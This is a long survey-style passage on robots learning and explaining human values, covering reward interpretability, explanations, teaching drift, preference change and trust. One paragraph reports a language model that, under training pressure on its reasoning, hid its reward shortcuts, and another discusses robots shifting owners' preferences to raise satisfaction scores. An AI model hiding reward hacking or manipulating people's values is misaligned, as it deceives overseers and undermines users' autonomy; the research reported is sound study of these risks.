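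The right grouping also depends on the user. "Wet ground" is enough for someone who plans delivery times, but a cleaner who has to clean up the tracks may care a lot whether it is mud or water. Sanneman's experiments suggested that designers need to fit the groups to the domain, the context and the person. The experiments also used teams of different sizes, and people rated the situations with more robots more favourably. Sanneman suggests that several robots with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few with complicated plans.

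### Reading a reward function and foreseeing its effects

Even people who build such systems have trouble judging a reward function by reading it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) recruited 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximize a reward function. The task involved a simulated agent that has to find food and water on a small grid and spend as little time hungry as possible. For each pair of reward functions, the practitioners had to pick the one that better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 sample runs. When they had only the functions and the ranked runs, they chose the function that led to better behaviour 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance.

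In another condition, practitioners also saw an alignment score for each function. The score, a version of Kendall's coefficient that adjusts for ties, compares the expert's ranking of behaviours with the ranking the reward function implies. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a car whose reward function gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that crashes one time in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so the function ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rank it below. The two rankings disagree on one of the six pairs of behaviours, which gives a score of about 0.67.

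The 11 practitioners chose the right reward function 93% of the time when they had the score, and 95% when they also had a plot of the two rankings. Their average workload rating on a 7-point scale fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the score alone and to 1.83 with both. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". The practitioners were choosing a function before training began and had no robot to work with, but a teammate who reads a robot's weights faces much the same difficulty with less expertise.

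The score also requires someone to rank the sample runs first, and the reported times don't include that work. The score covers only behaviour like that in the sample, so a function can score high on runs from one part of the task and still fail elsewhere. A coffee robot's owner who saw a score of 0.67 would know that something was wrong, but not that the laptop was in danger. In the study, people who also had the plot could see which behaviours the function ranked differently.

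### A running plan and a summary afterwards

The timing of an explanation can matter as much as its content. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) studied a robot that had learned to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot combined a planner that had learned the usual sequences of actions such as push, twist and pull with a model that chose the next action from the forces on the gripper. The experiment concerned the robot's ability and its next action, not its priorities.

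Each of 150 people watched the robot succeed once and fail once. One group saw only the videos. Other groups also saw the robot's plan unfolding in real time, the forces on its gripper, or both. The last group read a short text afterward summarizing why the robot had succeeded or failed. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle, and predicted its next action in new videos without explanations.

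| What people saw with the videos | Trust compared with no explanation | Predictions compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in real time | Higher | More accurate |
| Forces in real time | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Plan and forces in real time | Higher | More accurate |
| Text summary afterwards | No significant difference | More accurate |

The text summary helped people to predict the robot without making them trust it more. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that seeing the plan at every step gave people a sense that the robot was making rational decisions, and that a summary after the event did not. Judging explanations only by the trust they earn would therefore miss what people learned from the summary.

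The most persuasive display showed only the robot's plan, which partly explained the robot's success. People who saw it trusted the robot more than people who saw no explanation. But the display left out the force model, which mattered most for the hardest cap, on the bottle that the robot had to pinch. For that bottle, the force model alone did better than the planner alone, and the two together did best.

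### Correcting a person's picture of the task

These explanations tell everyone much the same thing, or adapt only their wording. A robot can also work out what a particular person has misunderstood and correct it. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person who makes a poor move is reasoning well from an incomplete reward function. Their robot keeps a separate model of the person for each combination of rules the person might know. It finds the model that best fits the person's moves, uses it to simulate how the task would end, and looks for the single missing rule that would help most. The robot states that rule if the correction is worth the interruption.

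Twenty-six people each solved a puzzle like Sudoku at a table with a robot arm. The person and the robot each filled half of a board with coloured blocks. No colour could appear twice in a row or touch itself, even diagonally. When a person was about to place a block that would make the puzzle impossible to finish, the robot interrupted. It warned one group only that the move would lead to failure, while for another group it also named the rule the players would eventually have to break.

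Eight of the 10 games with warnings but no reasons ended in failure, compared with two of the 10 with both. Tabrez and colleagues had not expected this difference, because the warning came in time to prevent the mistake in both groups. In the survey, people who received warnings without reasons said they had not trusted the robot, because the move looked fine to them and the robot didn't explain its objection. Of the two people who failed despite hearing a reason, one was too absorbed to take in the warning, and the other had begun to see the robot as a rival.

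The samples are very small, but the explanation in the puzzle clearly changed what people did, whereas the scouts' longer explanations made no further difference. People could ignore a bare instruction in the puzzle, but when the robot gave a reason, they could check it on the board. They could also see from the reason what the robot was trying to achieve, because both players were working to the same rules.

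That shared aim limits how widely the result applies. The robot knew the correct rules, so a disagreement always meant that the person was wrong. If its reward function left out the laptop, a robot using the same method would take its owner's long detours as a sign of ignorance and try to correct them. The method also looks only for rules the person is missing. Tabrez and colleagues leave aside cases where the person assumes an extra rule, such as an owner who wrongly believes the coffee robot cares about laptops. The method is hard to scale as well, since a reward function with 10 parts already needs 1,024 models of the person.

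### Explanations from language models

Language models let robots produce explanations in ordinary sentences without a template for every case. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes a robot guide dog for people who are blind or have low vision. The robot explains its movements around obstacles in real time. The study varied the amount and type of information the language model received about the situation. People who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the system more, and they particularly valued explanations that were informative and complete enough for their goals. Merker and colleagues instead use plain language to name the feature a robot arm is unsure about before the arm asks for demonstrations.

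The link between satisfaction and trust is hard to interpret, because a good explanation may raise trust, or someone who already trusts the dog may rate its explanations more highly. Neither rating shows whether the user could predict when the dog would stop and when it would go round. This gap is common. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reviews work on robots that reason about people's beliefs and notes that none of the studies judged the robots' explanations by the criteria of explainable AI.

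### Explanations that match what drives the behaviour

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the behaviour. The scouts' explanations were faithful by design, because the program took the route, its benefits and costs, and the current weights from the planner and put them into sentences. Participants' satisfaction ratings influenced the choice of template, but the content still came from the planner. Yuan and colleagues' results therefore show what people can learn from accurate explanations, but not what they would learn from plausible explanations that aren't based on the planner.

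Suppose two coffee robots both swing wide of the laptop. The first robot's reward function gives clearance from the laptop a weight of 70%. The second robot's reward function has no term for the laptop, and it swings wide only to make clear which cup it is fetching. A separate language model is given the camera image and the path but not the reward function, and it generates the same explanation for both robots, that they are keeping clear of the laptop.

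The owner can treat this sentence as evidence, just like an action, by asking how likely each kind of robot would be to produce it. Both are equally likely to, so an owner who thought the two kinds equally probable before reading the sentence should still think so afterwards. But an owner who believes that the sentence comes from the reward function, and that such sentences are right nine times out of ten, will be 90% sure that the robot is protecting the laptop. That confidence would be reasonable if the sentence did come from the reward function. Because it doesn't, the owner would have done better with no explanation. The same is true when a robot announces good intentions whatever its weights are.

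Giving the language model more information helps only if the information includes what the planner used. A detailed image of the table would make the sentence more specific, and probably more satisfying to read, but no more faithful. Training can also make a model's stated reasons a less accurate guide to its behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that put direct pressure on a language model's written reasoning. According to the report, the model's mentions of shortcuts to a high reward fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

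A designer can check a robot's explanations by changing one weight at a time. If the weight on clearance drops to zero and the robot still cites the laptop to explain its path, the explanation did not come from that weight. Users can't change the weights, but they could ask what the robot would do if the laptop were not there, then move it and watch. The robot's answer would be a counterfactual explanation. In a large comparison of explanation types in teams of people and software agents, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that counterfactual explanations had benefits and that confidence scores had shortcomings. Yuan and colleagues planned to let commanders ask the scouts such questions. If a commander could ask which route a scout would take if time did not matter, the answer would be a prediction the commander could test. The scouts' sentences about trade-offs did not provide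 one.

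## When the robot is learning the person's values at the same time

A robot that learns from its partner keeps changing its weights, so a person's accurate belief about them can later become wrong. The commanders in the Scout Exploration Game had this problem because the scouts revised their weights every round.

Suppose the coffee robot gives clearance from the laptop a weight of 30%, and the owner wants 70%. While the owner is out, a colleague guides the arm further from the laptop several times, and the weight rises to 70%. The owner returns, still thinking the weight is 30%, and repeats the lesson. At best, this wastes a few minutes. At worst, the robot treats the lesson as fresh evidence and gives clearance more weight than anyone wants. Ten identical detours would similarly make an observer overestimate a robot's aversion to mud.

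Most experiments on this problem concern task preferences, such as where a cup should go or how close a robot's arm may pass to a laptop. One concerns a rule for sorting cards, and none concerns moral values.

### Teacher-model drift

Mirenzi and Admoni use the term teacher-model drift for any gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. Drift arises when someone else teaches the robot, as in their example of the family and the dinner table, or when the robot draws a different conclusion from a lesson than the teacher expected. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites work suggesting that mismatches between people's teaching and robots' learning are systematic. If so, a robot might be able to anticipate them.

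In Mirenzi and Admoni's method, a lesson is a pair of examples with the better one marked. It rules out every set of weights that would rank the pair the other way. A lesson that rules out half of the remaining possibilities is worth 1 bit, and one that rules out three quarters is worth 2 bits. Drift uses the same unit:

drift = log₂(range of weights the teacher thinks the robot is still considering ÷ range it is actually considering)

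Counting in bits also shows why it helps to let the person choose the lessons. A robot that asks its own questions doesn't know the answers, so it gains at most 1 bit per question on average. If a question splits the possibilities into a quarter and three quarters, the robot gains 2 bits a quarter of the time and 0.42 bits the rest of the time, for an average of 0.81. A teacher who knows the right answer can aim for the 2 bits every time. But the teacher has to rely on their own model of the robot, so a lesson can fall short of its expected value by as much as the drift.

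### A summary or a correction

To reduce drift, the robot can make an understanding statement, which tells the teacher something about what it has learned. Mirenzi and Admoni compare two ways of choosing one. A mean statement summarizes the robot's own belief and is the same for every listener. For a targeted statement, the robot picks the true statement that most reduces the error in a particular teacher's idea of what it has learned. In the dinner table example, the first teacher might hear that the robot already knows where the mug goes.

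They illustrate the difference with two features. Since the overall size of the weights is fixed, each set of weights is a direction on a circle. The following angles reproduce their figures. The robot was considering every direction from 0° to 180° until one teacher gave a lesson that left only 0° to 45°. A second teacher missed this lesson and still believes the robot is considering the full 180°. The drift is log₂(180 ÷ 45), or 2 bits.

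From each statement, the second teacher learns that the robot's weights lie in a particular half of the circle. The summary is centred on the robot's average direction, 22.5°, so it rules out only directions more than 90° away. The targeted statement puts the edge of the half-circle at 45°, where the teacher's belief about the weights goes wrong.

| Statement | Directions the teacher thinks the robot is considering | Drift repaid | Drift left |
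|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° to 180° | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Summary | 0° to 112.5° | 0.68 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Targeted | 0° to 45° | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Without a statement, the second teacher might give a lesson that rules out 90° to 180°. The teacher expects the robot to gain 1 bit from it, but the robot learns nothing. The teacher does now know that the robot isn't considering those directions, so the drift falls to 1 bit. The teacher can learn the same thing from a statement without using up a lesson.

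The robot can't observe the teacher's picture, so it has to estimate it from the lessons the teacher has given and the statements the teacher has received. The estimate assumes that people absorb each statement completely and learn from their own lessons as the program does. If people update as slowly as they did in Biswas and colleagues' study of an AI assistant, the robot will stop correcting errors that its teacher still holds.

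### Teaching a robot to set the table

In simulations with four teachers taking turns, the robot reached a set level of agreement with the true weights after about 0.8 rounds per feature if the teachers' understanding of the robot was always up to date. Drift in their understanding raised this to 1.1 rounds, and targeted statements reduced it to 0.95. Summaries helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more they did no better than silence.

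Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot online where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants saw the correct arrangement, so they were teaching assigned preferences. They took turns with a simulated co-teacher, two rounds each, and never saw the co-teacher's lessons. Each person taught under three conditions: no statements, summaries and targeted statements. The robot showed each statement as two table arrangements with the preferred one marked, and people had to restate it in their own words before continuing.

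| Comparison | Robot's final agreement with the true weights | Regret removed by the person's own lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted statements against none | Higher (effect size 0.30) | More (0.24) |
| Targeted statements against summaries | Higher (0.24) | No significant difference (0.07) |

These effects are small. The right-hand column is the better test of whether statements improve people's teaching, because it leaves out the co-teacher's rounds. The co-teacher was a program with perfect knowledge of the robot, so it could build on whatever the participant had taught. In their own lessons, people taught better with a statement than without one, but there is no good evidence that tailoring the statement helped further.

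Both measures also concern what the robot learned, which is only indirect evidence of what people understood, because someone could read a statement correctly and still build a poor lesson. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, found a similar gap in simulation. They modelled a person who estimates what a robot believes about the person's preferences, and varied how reliably this simulated person chose the best action. The most reliable version formed an accurate picture of the robot's beliefs soonest, after about 80 steps, compared with 140 for a somewhat less reliable version. Yet the robot learned the less reliable version's preferences better. Li and colleagues suggest that a highly reliable person is less inclined to choose actions that teach the robot. They conclude that the robot can learn someone's values properly only if that person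 has an accurate picture of its beliefs, but that this alone is not enough.

### Correcting a single teacher's assumptions

Understanding statements come from earlier work on robots with one teacher. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) proposed a robot that models what its teacher thinks the robot knows. In the paper's example, a card game, the person sorts cards into piles and the robot has to work out the rule. If the robot says that reds belong in the first pile, the teacher may think the robot is certain when it still suspects that the rule is about diamonds. The robot would therefore begin each remark with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if".

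The same researchers later tested a version of this in person in *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026). A rule in the study might put red cards in one bin and blue cards in another, with green allowed in either. People teaching this rule tend to keep placing red and blue cards, which resemble the rule, and to neglect cards that would show that the rule isn't about shape. Because they are thinking about colour, they also tend to expect the robot's replies to be about colour. When the robot detected such a pattern, it told the person what they seemed to be teaching and named an alternative it had not yet ruled out.

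The analysis covered 30 people, each of whom taught three virtual robots. Only one robot made understanding statements. The other two could also make two remarks at a time, but only about their own uncertainty. After hearing two remarks, people chose more informative cards if one was an understanding statement. They rated feedback from the robot that made these statements as more useful, averaging 3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others. However, they were no more confident that they understood what this robot knew, and many said they couldn't tell the robots apart. Callaghan and colleagues conclude that people taught this robot better without necessarily being aware of it.

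### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

*Here's What I've Learned* uses the example of a robot learning to put away dishes to show how a question can mislead the person answering it. The robot already knows where to stack the dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that ends with the dishes stacked with a high path that leaves them unstacked. The robot would learn a lot about height from the answer, but the person would probably conclude that the robot still doesn't know where to stack the dishes.

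In the study's model, the observer infers that the robot is unsure about a feature if it varies between the options, and that the robot has learned the feature if it stays the same. A question meant only to reveal what the robot has learned would therefore stack the dishes correctly in both options and vary the height within each path. But the robot may learn nothing from the answer, because both paths can have the same average height. The researchers combined the two aims by adding the information the robot expects to gain to a multiple of the probability that the observer will correctly infer what the robot has and hasn't learned. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions become more revealing.

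In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot ask purely revealing questions and correctly identified the preferences it was unsure about. The researchers then compared combined questions with purely informative ones on a real robot arm. In one task, they prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve combined questions, the ten participants recognized that the robot had learned about the shelf but not about the cup. After twelve informative questions, the participants were unsure about everything, including what the robot had learned.

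The same ten people also taught the robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready to work alone. The robot had usually learned their preferences and was ready after two to four questions. With combined questions, people stopped after about six. With informative questions, they answered all twelve and still didn't let it start. This was reasonable, since nothing they had seen showed that the robot was ready.

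### Naming the feature the robot is unsure about

A more direct approach is for the robot to name what it is unsure about, as Merker and colleagues' robot arm does. It looks for a feature that varies a lot between a person's demonstrations, such as the distance from the laptop in their coffee example. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations don't show which is true, so the robot says it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

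Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. The researchers told them all four aims of the task: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. Each person gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. The table shows how much those demonstrations improved the robot's choice of paths, as a share of the reward gap between the best and worst available paths.

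| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Workload rating | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no context | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only naming the feature helped, and neither workload nor preference differed significantly. But most of the gain came from how the robot used the demonstrations. Because it had told people what to attend to, it could treat their new demonstrations as good evidence about that feature and weak evidence about the rest. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations made the robot slightly worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly.

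The explanation did change what people did. They reported concentrating on the named feature, and their handling of the other features became more variable. When they instead watched how the robot currently carried the mug, they often misidentified the feature it was weak on, even though they had the full list of features. This is a fairly direct sign that one demonstration reveals little about a robot's weights. The study favoured naming the feature, though, because the robot always named the right one. A robot that had to diagnose its own gaps would sometimes direct people to the wrong feature.

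Extra demonstrations also burden someone who has already struggled to convey everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead asks people to choose between two paths. Merker, Walker and Bobu tested two additions to this method in a simulated coffee task, again with 12 people. One was an informed prior, which keeps what the robot learned about well-demonstrated features and starts over on the neglected one. The other was an explanation that named the neglected feature, with a request to focus on it.

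After ten questions, each addition had significantly improved the reward the robot recovered, and each made the other more effective. People found it easier to answer explained questions and to understand their purpose, and they reported a lower workload. But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference.

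Some of their comments suggest why. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features themselves. People told to focus on clearance have to set aside the trade-off between clearance and everything else, which is what "values" means in most of these experiments. The same problem appeared in simulation. When the first demonstrations had neglected only one feature, learning with explanations improved quickly and then got worse. Every answer concerned the named feature, so its weight kept growing, and the other weights shrank because their overall size was limited. A coffee robot taught this way could become very careful around the laptop but start spilling coffee. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the explanation as the robot becomes less uncertain, but they have not yet tested whether changing the instruction partway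 through would confuse people.

### When the person changes too

All these methods assume that the person's values stay fixed. But one of the ten participants in the dish-stacking task changed their preferences several times, so the researchers couldn't tell when the robot was ready. The participant may have reconsidered on their own, or the robot's questions may have prompted them to.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose that designers plan for the person and the robot to influence each other. Their robot would estimate the person's state of mind and choose actions partly for their effect on it. If the person's trust was falling, for example, the robot might slow down or explain its movements, giving up some speed to repair the relationship. The robot would score both its progress on the task and the person's satisfaction.

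The case for modeling a robot's influence on people is that the robot will influence them anyway. Tsoi and colleagues argue that a designer who leaves this influence out of the model can't limit it, and that a robot rewarded for people's satisfaction may then learn to manipulate them unchecked. They acknowledge that a robot that can influence someone for good can also influence them for ill, which they call influential inseparability. As safeguards, they suggest limiting how fast the robot may change a person's trust and penalizing it for reducing the person's autonomy.

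Despite the title, the proposal is mainly about changes in trust, expectations, comfort and satisfaction, all of which can change while a person's values stay the same. The supporting evidence is a preliminary study in which students followed instructions to drive a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know which instruction the students had received gave competence ratings that correlated with it at 0.69. This supports the claim that a robot's movements affect how competent it seems, but doesn't settle whether working with a robot changes what people care about.

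Other authors argue that a robot's adaptation to a person can change what the person values. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) reasons that a robot which adapts to a person's preferences changes how the person behaves, and that people can form new preferences from their own behaviour. An owner who gets used to fast deliveries might start to care less about the laptop. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that existing alignment techniques can reward a system for questionable influence when people's preferences can change. A robot scored on its owner's satisfaction can raise its score by serving the owner's values or by shifting them towards what it already does.

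Such a shift would be hard to notice because it would look like the robot was learning. Suppose the owner begins with 70% of the weight on clearance and the robot is stuck at 40%. If the owner drifts to 50% over several months, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10 without the robot learning anything. The owner would report that the robot understands them better, and a test comparing the two sets of weights would also show improvement. Even knowing the robot's weights exactly would not reveal the shift, because the change was in the owner's own standard.

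Some change is harmless or welcome, so preventing all of it would be a mistake. An owner might learn from the robot that a wide detour is unnecessary when the cup has a lid. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing a person's expected preferences under the system with those they would have developed under a baseline, such as a human tutor in education, and setting numerical limits on both the total difference and the size of any single step. If the owner would have drifted to 65% while working with a human assistant, the robot accounts for 15 of the 20 points. Nobody can observe how one person would have changed under the baseline, so the limits depend on how well designers can estimate it.

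The evidence for unnoticed influence is stronger for behaviour than for values. Callaghan and colleagues' participants taught better without reporting much difference between the robots, and Goyal and colleagues' distracted walkers responded to a robot's movements without rating it differently. Neither study measured whether people's own priorities had changed. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* reports gains in trust and performance when a robot learned its partner's preferences, but such an experiment can't rule out that those preferences also changed unless it measures them again afterwards. A clearer test would record people's weights before they start, randomly assign them to robots with different fixed weights, and ask again weeks later about tasks that involve no robot. If each group's weights had shifted towards those of its robot, the robots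 would have changed what people value.

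## How a match or mismatch of values changes trust

Designers often assume that people will trust a robot more if it adopts their values. Bhat and colleagues found little research on this assumption, so they tested it on simulated people and then on students. They studied a task priority, the trade-off between a soldier's health and time. Other researchers have studied broader personal values, such as security and tradition, mostly with agents that only give advice.

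### A search mission with two priorities

In Bhat and colleagues' mission, a soldier searches a town building by building, and each may hold a gunman. A drone scans each building and reports the chance of a threat. A robot then recommends whether to use an armoured vehicle, and the person decides. The vehicle protects the soldier but takes about 15 seconds to deploy. Without it, the soldier loses 5 points of health if a gunman is inside.

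The person and the robot each have their own weights in the same formula:

reward = −(health weight × health cost) − (time weight × time cost)

The two weights add up to 1, and neither party's weights are the correct ones. In the simulation, meeting a threat without the vehicle has a health penalty of 10, and using the vehicle has a time penalty of 10. Since these penalties are equal, the vehicle is the better choice whenever the chance of a threat exceeds the time weight divided by the health weight.

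### How the model updates trust

The model draws the simulated person's trust, a number between 0 and 1, from a Beta distribution. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of this distribution, and its average is α ÷ (α + β). Each recommendation raises one of them:

- after a success, α increases by s
- after a failure, β increases by f

The step sizes s and f differ from person to person, and the researchers took them from an earlier experiment. A recommendation is a success if, given what was actually in the building, following it would bring the person at least as much reward as doing the opposite, measured by the person's own weights. The simulated person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. Otherwise, they decide for themselves, usually choosing the option with the higher expected reward.

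This simulated person keeps a score of the robot's advice but has no belief about the robot's weights. The size of a mistake doesn't affect the score, so a mistake that wastes 15 seconds lowers trust as much as one that leads to a gunshot wound.

### Losing trust while sharing values

Suppose the soldier and the robot both give health a weight of 0.8 and time a weight of 0.2. Using the vehicle always loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Going without it loses 0.8 × 10 = 8 points if there is a gunman and nothing if there isn't. The vehicle is the better choice when the chance of a gunman exceeds 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. If the chance is 0.3 at every site, going without the vehicle loses 2.4 points on average, so the robot is right to recommend it. But 70% of the time there is no gunman, so the soldier loses time for nothing and the advice counts as a failure.

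The table compares this robot with one that weights health and time equally, which never recommends the vehicle. It assumes 40 sites with 12 threats, starting values of 5 for both α and β, and steps of 1.

| | Robot that shares the person's weights (0.8/0.2) | Robot with equal weights (0.5/0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation at every site | Use the vehicle | Go without |
| Successes out of 40 | 12 | 28 |
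| Average trust at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average trust at the end | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Cost to the person of always following the advice | 80 points | 96 points |

The person ends up trusting the robot that shares their values about half as much as the one that doesn't, even though the robot that shares their values gives better advice by the person's own standard.

In Bhat and colleagues' simulation, the scan made such cases rarer. It usually read near 0.1 for an empty building and near 0.9 for an occupied one, and at 0.1 a robot with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would advise going without the vehicle. But with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the threshold for recommending the vehicle falls to about 0.05, so the robot recommends it even for buildings that are almost certainly empty. This fits the result that trust was generally very low when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious.

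Bhat and colleagues explain that the robot maximizes expected reward, while the person judges it by actual results. They suggest that a robot might do better to only partly adopt the values of an extremely cautious person. In their model, this could raise trust, but the robot would gain that trust by giving advice that is worse by the person's own values.

### Why the level of risk matters

Trust at the end of the simulated missions could fall very low when a cautious person had a risk-taking robot, or the reverse. The gap in trust between matched and mismatched pairs was wider when the chance of a threat at each site was 70% than when it was 30%.

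The robot with equal weights advises people to go without the vehicle. If 30% of sites hold threats, this advice looks right at the other 70%, but if 70% do, a cautious person sees it fail at most sites. Someone who gives health a weight of only 0.3 would be content in both cases, because they lose 3 points for meeting a gunman and 7 for using the vehicle. When Bhat and colleagues compared this robot with one that learned the person's weights, the learning robot earned more trust only from simulated people who put more than half their weight on health.

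The researchers conclude that trust requires matching values only when the risk is high. In the simulation, this follows from how the simulated people judge advice, since a mismatch can lower their trust only by leading to advice that turns out badly. The experiment with students used a high-risk mission, so it did not test whether real people overlook a mismatch when the risk is low.

Overlooking a mismatch can be sensible. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that handing every decision to an agent requires its values to match the person's nearly perfectly, but that handing over decisions in one particular context can be right despite a large mismatch. For example, a person with a health weight of 0.8 wants to use the vehicle when the chance of a threat is above 0.25, and a robot with a health weight of 0.6 recommends it above 0.67. If the scan's readings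 are always near 0.1 or 0.9, the robot always recommends what the person would choose, so the person loses nothing by following it.

### Students with three kinds of robot

In the human experiment, 24 students each completed three missions of 40 sites, 23 of which had threats. A different robot advised them in each mission, and nobody told them how the robots differed. The fixed robot kept its own weights and assumed that the student shared them. The non-adaptive learner estimated the student's weights to predict the student's trust and choices, but based its advice on its own weights. The adaptive learner estimated the student's weights and adopted them.

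Both learners used inverse planning. When a student rejected advice to go without the vehicle, the robot raised its estimate of the student's health weight. Accepted advice was less informative because, under the model, a student with a trust of 0.9 follows at least 90% of recommendations whatever their weights.

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, report this experiment alongside another with 30 students. The two differed in what the learning program assumed at the start. With the 24 students, it treated every possible health weight as equally likely, while with the 30, it used an estimate from earlier participants in the same game, who came from the same population and mostly favoured health.

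| | Fixed robot | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uninformed start (24 students)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| **Informed start (30 students)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
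| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

After an uninformed start, the adaptive learner did significantly better than both other robots on every measure in the table except team performance. Students also found it less frustrating and thought they had performed better with it, although they hadn't. Bhat and colleagues measured performance as the health and time left at the end, weighted by each student's stated priorities. The scan usually gave students enough information to decide for themselves, so they made similar choices whichever robot advised them. The adaptive learner's advice came to match those choices, and the researchers suspect this agreement raised trust and reduced workload.

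After an informed start, the only significant difference was that students were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the fixed robot. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the learner's small adjustments made it seem less predictable. With seven measures, one significant difference could also be due to chance.

### What a good starting estimate is worth

Trust averaged 0.73 for the fixed robot in the experiment with the informed start, compared with 0.65 for the adaptive learner after an uninformed start. The comparison is rough because these were different groups of students. Even so, people seem to have responded to advice that suited them, whether or not the robot had learned it during the mission. A robot that starts with suitable weights also avoids giving bad advice while it learns.

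The estimate was good partly because the students were alike. Most people care more about a soldier's health than about 15 seconds. Suppose half the users gave health a weight of 0.8 and the other half gave it 0.2. A robot that used the average, 0.5, would never recommend the vehicle. The users who favour speed would be happy with that, but the cautious ones would soon stop following its advice. Similarly, a manufacturer could safely assume that owners of a coffee robot don't want their laptops soaked, but owners may differ a lot in how long a detour they will accept.

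Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang describe an experiment in which 38 people each played seven risky pursuit games with a robot (in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). The robot treated each person as either risk-averse or risk-seeking. When this assumption was wrong, the team earned less reward and completed fewer games, and people rated the robot as less trustworthy.

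In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) found in simulations that an agent that infers its partner's attitude to risk coordinates better than one that assumes its partner is perfectly rational. To make some participants risk-averse, Smith and Zhang told them that large penalties were likely, and they told the others that penalties were small and unlikely. The two groups may therefore have differed in their beliefs about the dangers rather than in their values.

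### Similar personal values and trust

In all of these experiments, a robot with the wrong weights also gave advice that led to worse results, so it is hard to tell whether the mismatch in values or the worse results changed people's trust. Studies of personal values avoid this problem when people judge an agent without seeing any results.

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, used a questionnaire to rank ten values, including security, tradition and achievement, by their importance to each of 89 people. Each person then received advice from five text-based agents on rescuing a hostage. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, so they all seemed equally well informed. Each also made a suggestion based on two of the ten values, from the person's top two for one agent to their bottom two for another. For example, an agent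 that promoted security and self-direction advised handing the kidnapper to the police but left the choice of equipment to the person.

People trusted an agent more when they thought its values were similar to theirs. Kendall's coefficient for the two ratings was 0.46, and perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. The researchers tried to control how similar the agents seemed, but people rated the agent built on their third- and fourth-ranked values as more similar to them than the one built on their top two. The result is therefore only a correlation, and people may have assumed that an agent they already trusted shared their values.

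Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that some of the values people ranked highest had little to do with rescuing a hostage. They also suspect that people sometimes inferred different values from the suggestions than the researchers intended. The second explanation matters for robots because it means people can misjudge an agent's values from a few sentences.

A more recent study, *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025), controlled similarity by showing 116 people charts comparing their own values with those of two advisers, one similar to them and one not. The advisers were AI systems for half the participants and human for the other half. Participants then imagined dilemmas in finance, healthcare and hiring. They were more willing to seek and follow advice from the similar adviser, and with AI advisers both effects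 were large (0.92 and 1.63 standard deviations).

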